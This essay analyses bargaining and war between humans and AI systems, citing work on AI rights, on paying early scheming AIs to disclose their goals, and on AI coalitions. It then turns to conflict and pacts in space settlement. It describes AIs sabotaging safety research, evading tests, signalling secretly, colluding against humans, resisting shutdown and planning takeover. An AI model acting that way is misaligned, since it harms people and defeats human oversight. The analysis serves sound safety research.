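People can't show a rival the code that will govern their decisions, and they can't merge with an AI into a joint successor, as two AIs might. An agreement between humans and AI systems would have to rely more on older ways of keeping peace, such as deterrence, trade and reputation. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model and finds a significant chance that these would not be enough, even if both sides pursued their interests rationally.

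Goldstein limits the question to AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can plan around what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. Humans could control much weaker systems. He thinks bargaining models no more apply to much stronger ones than they do to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses less in a war as the gap in power grows.

If the AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only a thousandth of all resources, it would insist on at least about 98.9% of them. Some peaceful division would still be better than war for both sides, but the AI would gain so little by choosing peace that a minor inconvenience could make it prefer war.

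### Why the two sides might fail to agree

Humans and AIs may disagree about who would win a war. If war destroys a fifth of the resources, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 125%. They could reach a deal if each thought it had a 60% chance, but not if each thought it had a 70% chance.

Goldstein gives many reasons to expect large errors. A score on a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of military strength. There has never been a war between humans and AIs, and some weapons that kill people would not damage software. AI systems also behave unpredictably in new situations, and even their developers don't understand how they reach their decisions.

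Goldstein expects humans and an AI to disagree about who would win a conflict, because they will analyze evidence differently and bluff. Uncertainty alone wouldn't cause this disagreement, since both sides could be equally unsure. He also expects many people to assume that an AI can never be more than a docile tool. Leaders who were certain of winning would demand 80% of the resources, and the AI would accept that only if it put its own chance of winning at 25% or less.

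His remedies are better tests of militarily relevant abilities, research into how AI systems reason, war games, and AI systems that analyze data more like people do. The last may be less necessary if Shulman is right that well-trained systems will make the same predictions whoever builds them, but human leaders would still have to believe a prediction that they were going to lose.

A second problem is that AI systems keep getting stronger. In the bargaining model, this gives humans a reason to attack before they fall behind, and the AI a reason to strike before humans do. Goldstein expects the shift in power to be large because more data and computing power reliably improve AI models, and fast because some abilities appear suddenly and AI systems may improve their own successors. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a state using force to prevent a sudden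 shift in power.

Off-switches and self-improvement are two of the things humans and AIs would most want to bargain over, and an agreement on either would change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and one that won the right to improve itself would be stronger. Even a compromise that permitted a little self-improvement would allow a small shift in power.

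Goldstein would limit how fast AI capabilities grow and how far AI systems can improve other AI systems. This addresses the cause directly, but humans would have to agree among themselves on the limits and detect anyone who broke them.

Goldstein's third concern is that a war between humans and AIs would be hard to keep limited. In his illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore limit the war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

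Human enemies have often kept their conflicts limited without a formal agreement. They relied on what Schelling called focal points, limits that both sides recognize as natural places to stop, such as a shoreline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. These limits work best when each side has something similar to lose. A state may spare its enemy's cities to protect its own, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians. Their data centers may even be inside human cities, so an attack on the AI would also kill people.

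Goldstein proposes creating the missing similarities. Developers could keep civilian and military AI systems clearly separate. Humans could publish what the physicist Leo Szilard called a "price list", naming for each human city the group of computers they would destroy if AI systems destroyed that city. Or humans could give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica.

A territory would give the AIs something to lose, but it would also give them a place to build weapons in secret. Goldstein also suggests making it harder for AI systems to act together, such as by building them on different designs and giving them loyalties to different countries. But AI systems that cannot act together would also find it hard to uphold a treaty as a group.

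### Why trust is harder than between two AIs

Humans have a great advantage in negotiating with an AI because they can copy it, test it thousands of times and erase its memory of each test. But they cannot reliably read its intentions. Another AI might do better, because it could examine far more of the first AI's workings and might be built in a similar way.

The AI has even less basis for trusting humans than they have for trusting it. It cannot inspect a human mind, and its developers can train it on false documents, so an offer that looks genuine might be another test. Even if a promise is honest, the successors of the people who made it might not keep it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites factory farming as evidence that people seldom protect other beings out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice.

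Two AI systems each have some reason to value rules that protect the weaker side, because either might fall behind. In an agreement between humans and an AI, however, both sides know that new generations of chips will make AI more capable without doing the same for humans. The AI can therefore expect to need the agreement's protection less every year, while humans can expect to need it more.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

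Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein start from the law as it stands. An AI system is its owner's property, so a company may shut down or retrain one that has the wrong goals, and the police and courts will take the company's side. An AI that cares about its goals therefore has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein count shutting down or retraining an AI as an attack on it, and give these payoffs, with the humans' first:

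| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein model humans and AI systems as players in a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. They acknowledge that this assumes offense has the advantage, and that other payoffs would give a different game, such as a stag hunt.

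Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to be shut down. Giving it only a right not to be deleted doesn't help either. Humans could still make it work for them, and it might accept that if it got more than the 1,000 it could expect from war. Humans would keep to the arrangement only if they got more than the 3,000 they would have from leaving the AI alone. Together the two sides need more than 4,000. If a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000, as in the table, humans can pass on enough of that to satisfy the AI, but no division of 3,999 would satisfy both sides.

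Such a right is also hard to trust, because every gain for the AI is a loss for the humans, who will be tempted to revoke the right. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because whoever broke it might destroy the courts that would enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time.

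In their model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. For an impatient AI, though, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth $\delta$ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth

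$$\frac{3}{1-\delta},$$

which is more than 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. An AI that traded once a day would have to value next year's gains at about 80% or more of this year's. If it traded once a week, the figure would be about 97%.

Even if trade is worth more than attack, both sides still have to trust each other. Suppose a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to each side and the other payoffs stay the same. Each should keep trading only if it sees at least a 50% chance that the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough. More valuable trade lets the two sides keep cooperating despite more suspicion. Salib and Goldstein add that granting AI systems rights would itself signal that humans intended to cooperate.

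Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade promotes peace. In one review of research on trade and war, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as linked it with conflict. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between the two groups today. But in these cases neither side could easily destroy the other, and close trading partners have still gone to war, as Britain and Germany did in 1914.

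### An AI that trades now and attacks later

An AI that expects to have a decisive first strike in a few years might do best by trading until then and attacking afterward. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attacker gets 5,000 in total however much it has already earned from trade, and the value of an attack never rises. A real AI could keep what it had earned and spend it on weapons or research. Suppose it values all future trade at 6,000. It will keep the peace while an attack is worth 5,000, but not once better weapons have raised that to 7,000. Humans who expected this would have a reason to end the arrangement early.

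Salib and Goldstein recognize this danger, but reply that the AI would lose its reasons for peace only if it were extraordinarily powerful. It would have to be nearly certain of winning, with weapons that killed people too fast for them to respond and left the world's resources intact. Otherwise, humans facing defeat could destroy much of what the AI wanted to seize.

Such an AI might also still benefit from hiring people. Suppose an hour of its time can produce either $1,000 of research or ten repairs to a data center. Each repair it does itself costs it $100 of research, so it gains by paying a person less than $100 to do it. If the AI becomes ten times better at research but no better at repairs, it will pay up to $1,000 per repair. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it can make human work more valuable as AI improves.

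Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the argument has limits. The AI might need the energy that keeps people alive, or people might be unable to do anything that would save it valuable time. In this example, a cheap repair robot would end the trade. The AI would then have little reason to keep people alive unless attacking them would cause it significant losses.

Salib and Goldstein also argue that, at worst, rights would delay a war that would otherwise start almost at once. But delay can be harmful if it turns a war humans might win into one they would certainly lose. In that case, if humans have a 70% chance of winning an immediate war, granting rights improves their chances of survival only if it is more than 70% likely to produce a lasting peace. The case for rights is therefore stronger when humans are less likely to win a war today.

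Salib and Goldstein would reduce the danger by attaching duties to AI systems' rights. Courts would stop recognizing an AI's property and contracts if it used its wealth to become more able to harm people. This could work as long as the AI depended on courts and banks and as long as others could see what it was buying. It would not deter an AI that was ready to attack, since the attack would also destroy whoever would impose the penalty.

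The argument that trade gives AI systems a reason to keep peace with humans is strongest when neither side could win a conflict quickly and with little damage. An AI would need weapons that made such a victory possible before it could ignore the benefits of trade, and pessimists expect advanced AI to invent them.

### Paying an AI to reveal what it knows

An AI is easier to bargain with if it will never get the chance to strike. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, proposes paying early schemers for their help. A schemer is an AI that works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. An early one is too weak to have a real chance of taking over, but it might know things that would help humans stop a more dangerous successor.

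In Redwood's opening story, an AI company's model sabotages safety research in March 2028 to hide its real goals, and nobody finds out. In December the company deploys a stronger model, also with the wrong goals, which eventually takes over. A deal with the first model might have provided enough warning to prevent the takeover.

The deal could work like this:

1. The developer offers the AI money in return for admitting and demonstrating its hidden goals, ending its sabotage, and reporting security flaws or secret signals between AI systems.
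2. The money goes to an independent foundation, whose trustees have a duty to represent the AI's interests.
3. The developer trains the AI on documents about the deal, so that other copies of it know the terms.
4. The foundation holds most of the money until the dangerous period is over and investigators have better tools. They then check the records to see whether the AI kept its word.
5. The AI can spend what it has earned on anything harmless, such as computing time or a cause it cares about.

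An early scheming AI may have no better option than a deal with humans. Newer models will soon replace it, and they may not share its goals. It could try to shape its successor's goals, but it would have to do so secretly, and its own developers failed at the same task with more resources. It could help a later AI take over and hope for a reward, but it can't reach an agreement with that AI before it exists, whereas it can already negotiate with humans.

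Suppose an early scheming AI thinks it has a 1% chance of taking over. If humans offer it 5% of future resources and it sees a 40% chance that they will keep the promise, the offer is worth 2% of future resources in expectation, so it should accept. A stronger AI with a 30% chance of taking over would need an offer of at least 75%, assuming the same 40% chance that humans keep their promise. Redwood acknowledges that AIs strong enough to take over would probably refuse a deal.

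This calculation assumes the AI always values twice as many resources twice as much. An AI that would be almost as happy with a small share as with everything is much easier to satisfy. Even if it had a 30% chance of taking over, it would prefer a 40% chance of receiving that small share. In the LessWrong discussion of *Making deals with early schemers*, one commenter thought the possibility of such AIs made the case for deals extremely strong.

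The foundation is meant to make the offer believable, but this works only if the AI trusts the foundation's trustees more than it trusts the company. Redwood also suggests that developers make small deals soon and honor them, and agree on a special marker to use only when they are telling an AI the truth. A developer would need to promise payment for disclosure itself, because an AI that reveals its goals can't take the information back if talks fail. The developer would also need evidence before paying, since a harmless AI might claim to be scheming.

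*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends giving priority to deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon, rather than trying to make long-term human promises more believable. Such deals don't require the AI to trust long-term promises. However, an AI waiting to be paid has a stake in humans remaining in control, and it loses that stake once it is paid.

Neither kind of payment would restrain an AI that expected to win a war later, because once it had won, it could take whatever was in the foundation's account. Redwood's deals are more useful for learning about such an AI than for restraining it. An earlier model could reveal how it evades tests or how its copies signal to one another, and developers could look for the same methods in its successor.

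### Humans as the third party

If several powerful AI systems exist, humans may have allies among them. This hope underlies Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's one-in-ten argument that, among a large number of AIs, some would almost certainly share humanity's values.

How much this helps depends on how many friendly systems humans need. The table shows the chance of having enough if each AI independently has a 10% chance of being friendly.

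| Number of AIs | If 5% of them must be friendly | If 20% of them must be friendly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 13% |
| 100 | 98% | 0.2% |

If a small minority of friendly AIs is enough to protect humans, adding more AIs makes humans much safer. But if a fifth of the AIs must be friendly, humans are far worse off with a hundred than with one, because the friendly share will almost certainly be too small. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say only that a critical mass would have to be friendly. Offense-dominant weapons raise the number needed, since a few friendly systems can't protect people from a weapon that any unfriendly system can use.

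The AIs may also fail together. Companies use similar data and training methods, so a mistake in a shared method could give all their systems the wrong goals. If there is a 10% chance that the method works for every AI and a 90% chance that it works for none, a hundred AIs are no safer than one.

War between the AIs could kill people even if nobody intended it to. If humans need only one of 20 AIs to be friendly, they have better odds than with a single AI unless the chance of a war that kills them is above 89%. If they need four friendly ones, a 25% chance of such a war is enough to make the single AI safer. Humans are more vulnerable in a war than the AIs are because they need food, clean air and a habitable climate.

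Peace between the AIs could also be dangerous if its terms sacrificed human interests. Joining a coalition, as small states do, might not protect humans. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria maintained the balance of power among themselves partly by dividing up Poland, which ceased to exist as a state in 1795.

Suppose two AIs each have 45% of the world's power and humans have 10%, and the larger side always wins. Either AI could defeat the other with human help, so both have reason to offer humans a good deal. But the AIs could join forces to attack the humans and gain 5 percentage points each. They would leave humans alone if each would lose more than that in the attack, but a weapon that reduced their losses could make attacking worthwhile. If one AI had 60% of the power, human support wouldn't change which AI won.

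Humans might not know that the AIs were negotiating. Two AI systems that built a joint successor might be able to check its goals in ways that no person could follow. Humans could ask a friendly AI to represent them, but they would first have to know which AI was friendly.

Paying AIs to disclose secret pacts might help here, because any member could sell the secret. If each of five members independently had a 20% chance of accepting such an offer, the chance that at least one would accept would be about 67%. But if members could read each other's code, they might make disclosure much less likely by admitting only systems that would refuse.

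In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents acted together on a plan that no human had approved. This doesn't show that AIs could make a lasting pact or would use one against humanity.

### Whether humans could copy a winning strategy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more general reason for hope in 2019, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that whatever an AI with the wrong goals might do to gain influence over the long-term future, humans with the same resources and equally capable AIs on their side could do something similar. For example, if the AI gets rich by investing, humans can make the same investments. So if humans start with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence. Christiano also listed many ways in which the assumption could fail.

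The strategy-stealing assumption holds that humans can copy any strategy an AI could use to gain influence. Offense-dominant weapons make it less reliable because some strategies work only for whoever uses them first. Humans could copy an AI's plan for a disarming strike, but they would have to carry it out before the AI did. The side with 99% of the resources might then be able to win, as the assumption predicts, but it might also have a reason to start a war.

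Other strategies wouldn't help humans even if humans moved first. An engineered plague could kill people without affecting software, but humans have no weapon that would destroy every hostile AI without harming people. An AI that doesn't need a living planet can also threaten to ruin Earth, which humans can't credibly do. With weapons like these, an AI with 1% of the world's resources might be able to destroy a side with the other 99%.

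Humans could reduce their disadvantage against AI systems by becoming harder to kill. Clean indoor air, protective masks and stored food would weaken some of the strategies that only an AI can use. They would also make attacking people harder, which would give AI systems more reason to keep an agreement with humans.

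## Whether a peace would last across space and over very long times

Settling other planets would make humanity harder to wipe out, because no single plague or war could reach everyone quickly. But it could also create new rivals with new weapons, and these rivals would be too far apart to inspect one another or punish a cheater quickly.

### The case that settling space leads to war

The best-known case against space settlement is the political scientist Daniel Deudney's 2020 book *Dark Skies*. According to *Is space colonization desirable?*, Deudney argues that unrestrained expansion into space would probably increase the threat of large-scale violence. The danger starts in Earth orbit, because armed forces and economies already depend on satellites. Perkovich (2022) quotes Deudney's description of orbit as "the utility room of our crowded planetary apartment building". A Pentagon official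 told Perkovich that if the United States and China fought a conventional war, attacks on each other's satellites would be the most likely trigger for nuclear war.

Anyone who can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one toward it. *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy* (2017), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, calls planets a deathtrap in a space war because they are easy to see and their orbits are predictable. Millidge expected that a spacefaring power could fairly easily capture an asteroid 10 kilometers across, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, and send it at Earth. This is speculation, since such an asteroid weighs about a trillion tonnes and the most anyone has achieved so far is NASA's 2022 test, which changed the speed of a 160-meter asteroid by about 3 millimeters per second.

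In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Émile Torres extended the argument to other stars. Settlers in different environments would evolve, or redesign themselves, into different species with different values, and might understand one another poorly. No government could police them all, because its orders would take years to arrive. Each settlement would therefore have reason to fear the others, as people do in Thomas Hobbes's account of life without a ruler. According to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres concludes that the longer humanity delays colonization, the better. *Colder War* argues that mutual deterrence would fail in space and that preemptive strikes would be almost certain.

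In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, Milan Ćirković calls this Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and worries that people will delay settlement because of it. The Bayesian Investor blog's review of Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2023) objects that Deudney gives little support for the claim that his own policies would turn out better.

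Settlements with diverging values and no common ruler have reasons to distrust each other, but whether an attack would work depends partly on how distance affects weapons.

### From Earth orbit to Mars

Strategists disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage even in the space just above Earth. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that attackers have built-in advantages there, which could increase the incentive to strike first, but that deterrence and arms control could still prevent war. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that the balance is shifting decisively toward defense because some networks now have thousands of satellites, so destroying a few achieves little.

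Distance gives the defender more time. In 80,000 Hours' *Anders Sandberg on war in space* (2023), Sandberg points out that a missile fired at someone on Mars would take months to arrive, and the target could move away in that time. This is compatible with Millidge's warning about planets, because a planet can't get out of the way as a spacecraft can.

### Two settlements ten light-years apart

Suppose one settlement fires a projectile at another that is $d$ light-years away, at a fraction $\beta$ of the speed of light. The light from the launch gets there first. If the defender sees it, the warning in years is

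$$d\left(\frac{1}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

The table uses a distance of ten light-years.

| | 90% of light speed | 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Time in flight** | 11.1 years | 10.1 years |
| **Warning if the defender sees the launch** | 1.1 years | 37 days |
| **Warning if the defender first sees the projectile one light-day away** | 2.7 hours | 15 minutes |
| **Energy of each kilogram** | 28 megatons of TNT | 131 megatons of TNT |

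These figures follow from known physics. Whether anyone could build such a projectile, or notice its launch from ten light-years away, is speculation.

The pessimists are right that the weapon would be terrible and could arrive with little warning. The energy needed to launch it might not be much protection. Getting 1,000 tonnes to 90% of light speed would take as much energy as humanity uses in nearly two centuries at today's rate, but a civilization that captured all the Sun's light could collect that much in under a thousandth of a second.

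However, the attacker has to aim using a picture that is ten years old at launch and 21 years old when the projectile arrives. A habitat drifting in open space that changed its speed by 1 meter per second at the start of those 21 years would end up about 670,000 kilometers from where the attacker expected it. The projectile could carry sensors and steer toward the habitat's new position, but the attacker must have launched enough projectiles for all the habitats it wants to hit. If the number of habitats doubled every five years, the attacker's picture would show only about one in 19 of those that existed at impact.

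The defender only has to make the projectile miss, not destroy it. If the defender fires a laser as soon as it sees the launch, the beam meets the slower projectile about half a light-year away. A sideways push of 0.35 meters per second there would make it miss an Earth-sized planet, unless it can steer back. The beam meets the faster projectile only 18 light-days away, where the push has to be about 4 meters per second. The necessary push is small in both cases, but hitting a small, dark object at that distance would require technology nobody has.

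The attacker also can't be sure of preventing retaliation. The victim sees the launch in year 10 and can fire back at once, before the attack lands in year 11. The attacker wouldn't see this second launch until year 20, and the projectiles would arrive in year 21 even if nobody on the victim's planet survived. Forces hidden away from the planet could retaliate even without warning of the attack.

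As with any second strike, the victim has to know who attacked. An attacker could send a ship far off to one side and launch from there, so that the victim would blame somebody else. If several settlements were in range, this might be the best argument for *Colder War*'s pessimism.

### Wars between galaxies

Wiblin, in *War in space* (2026), presents a later analysis by Millidge of a war between two neighboring galaxies, each home to a civilization that uses the energy of all its stars. They are 2.5 million light-years apart, have invented everything useful there is to invent, and know no way around the speed of light. Wiblin describes three kinds of weapons:

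- **Lasers.** Stars' worth of power, focused on one spot, would arrive without warning. At the $10^{35}$ watts Wiblin gives, a beam would deliver enough energy to blow Earth apart in about a millisecond. (He says a few microseconds, but his own figures give a millisecond.) The attacker would be aiming at where things were five million years before the beam arrived, so it could hit stars and planets but not habitats that moved at random.
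- **Fast projectiles.** They can steer toward a moving target, but at 90% of light speed they arrive about 280,000 years after the light of their launch.
- **Invasion fleets.** They have to slow down before they arrive, which takes a great deal of fuel and makes them visible for thousands of years.

A careful defender would spread its population over billions of moving habitats, watch the space around its galaxy, keep hidden weapons for retaliation, and hunt down any self-replicating machines that got in. Millidge compares attacking such a civilization to "trying to punch holes in a fog". Wiblin concludes that the attacker would almost certainly spend more than it could gain, and that its disadvantage grows with distance.

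The delays and the need to brake are physics. The rest depends on guesses about engineering and motives, and the conclusion could fail in several ways:

- The defense is expensive. Wiblin acknowledges that scattered habitats use energy less efficiently than collectors built around stars. A civilization that stayed with the collectors would be richer and much easier to destroy.
- An attacker might value destruction for its own sake, in which case a poor return wouldn't stop it.
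- Wiblin considers only physical weapons. A message also travels at the speed of light, costs very little and doesn't have to brake. If it could take over the computers that received it, distance would be much less protection.
- Physics may hold surprises. Some physicists have speculated that empty space could collapse into a more stable state, in a bubble that would grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If somebody could start one deliberately, spreading out would hardly help. Nobody knows whether that is possible.

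Humanity is currently an easy target in this analysis because nearly everyone lives on one planet. Wiblin thinks an alien attack in the next thousand years is very unlikely, since none has come in the past billion years. Attacks by other humans or by AI systems from Earth are a more pressing concern, and they would start at short range.

### The race to settle first

If defense has the advantage between stars or galaxies, whoever settles a place first will probably keep it. Wiblin expects a settlement phase of a few million years to decide almost permanently who owns what. But this makes the period just before settlement more dangerous, because a small lead could let one power claim a galaxy.

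If two rival powers on Earth send out ships at the same speed, the one that launches a year earlier reaches every star first. The other power could still overtake it with faster ships. If the earlier ships travel at 90% of light speed and the later ones at 99%, the later ones catch up ten years after they launch. So neither side could be confident of its lead, and each would have reason to hurry.

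Like the declining state in Fearon's model, a power that expected to lose this race might attack while its rival was still building its ships. Waiting would also be risky because the Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and the first power to collect even a small part of it could soon outproduce everyone on Earth. An advantage for defense in the distant future can therefore increase the incentive to attack today, unless the powers agree on how to divide space before anyone leaves.

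### A pact that travels with the settlers

Such an agreement would have to hold when nobody on Earth could enforce it. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could make this possible. They are writing about institutions in general, but a pact between settlers could work like this:

1. Before any ships leave, the powers agree on terms and build an AI system whose goal is to enforce them.
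2. Every ship carries an identical copy. The copy controls the settlement's weapons, or at least is strong enough to stop anyone from misusing them.
3. Each settlement stores the system many times over and keeps correcting errors.
4. When a hard case comes up, the settlement starts a fresh copy of the original and asks it to decide.
5. If two settlements meet after a long separation and disagree, they follow a procedure that both have preserved from the beginning.

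Punishment then no longer has to cross space, because each settlement has its own enforcer. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, applies the same idea to treaties between countries. MacAskill adds that each side would have to verify that all the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. Powers settling other star systems would have to do this before departure, because an inspector sent later would take more than ten years to reach even a fairly near settlement.

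Preserving the system's data is relatively easy. Suppose the data takes up ten trillion bits, and a settlement stores each bit five times and once a day resets any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of changing on a given day, the chance of any bit being wrong after a billion years is about 4%. With seven copies, it is about one in eight billion.

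Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their argument solid. They are less sure that people can give AI systems exactly the intended goals, or that those goals would never change. Leaving aside aliens, they still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

### What could corrupt the enforcers

An AI system can change its mind even if its data is perfectly preserved. To enforce anything, it has to learn about a changing world, and learning may alter its goals. It might also interpret a ban on "weapons" differently after ten thousand years of inventions. Communication delays make this worse. If an AI thinks a thousand times faster than a person, waiting 20 years for a reply from a settlement ten light-years away would be like waiting 20,000 years.

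Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking several original copies, giving each the evidence in a different order, and checking whether they agree. Copies that know less could also supervise those that have learned more. As a last resort, a settlement could forbid the research that caused the trouble, or even stop all technological and philosophical progress, which would preserve the settlement but require an enormous sacrifice.

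Identical copies of an AI system are easy to compare, but they share every flaw, including any mistake in the original goals. Different designs would be harder to defeat all at once, but they might come to interpret the terms of the peace differently.

Settlers could also tamper with their own enforcer and send home false reports. If a million settlements each had a one-in-a-million chance of having a corrupted enforcer, there would be one corrupted enforcer on average. The others could probably contain it if defense has the advantage, but if one settlement could destroy the rest from a distance, a single failure might end the peace.

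The biggest gap concerns people who never join the pact. Finnveden and colleagues' case for lasting stability assumes an institution that already dominates militarily and economically, and can stop others from leaving to build a rival. Several powers in a pact would have to exercise that control jointly. One ship that left early, without an enforcer, could found a civilization outside the pact.

### Peace on bad terms

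The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but Aten and gave his monuments names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, the old religion returned and Egyptians tore down many of the monuments. Finnveden and colleagues mention him as a ruler who might have made his wishes permanent if he had had a way to do so.

MacAskill imagines Stalin training AI systems to be close copies of himself and filling the government, police and army with them. Such a regime could survive its founder's death. It might not need to frighten anyone, because it could design its future citizens to approve of it.

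A pact that forbade settlements from interfering in one another's affairs could make this worse. The defensive advantage that protected a peaceful settlement would equally protect one that tortured its inhabitants, and a neighbor that wanted to rescue them would have to fight across light-years. Torres's concern about suffering could therefore come true even in a galaxy without war.

The terms could also be unfair without being cruel. Powers that negotiated in a hurry might divide the stars according to who had the most rockets at the time, or leave out people and AI systems with no weapons to bargain with. On Earth, those left out could hope to renegotiate later, but an enforcer designed never to change its terms would treat any attempt to renegotiate as a violation.

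Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. The powers could also start with terms that last a few decades and extend them as they learn more. But the speed of light limits how well either approach would work across the galaxy. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so sending a proposal from one edge to every voter and getting the results back would take up to 200,000 years.

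Short terms also create a new commitment problem each time the pact is about to expire if one member is growing stronger. The powers could reduce that danger by making the rules for dividing territory and using weapons last much longer than the rules for life inside each settlement. Each settlement could then correct its own laws without reopening the question of who owns which stars.
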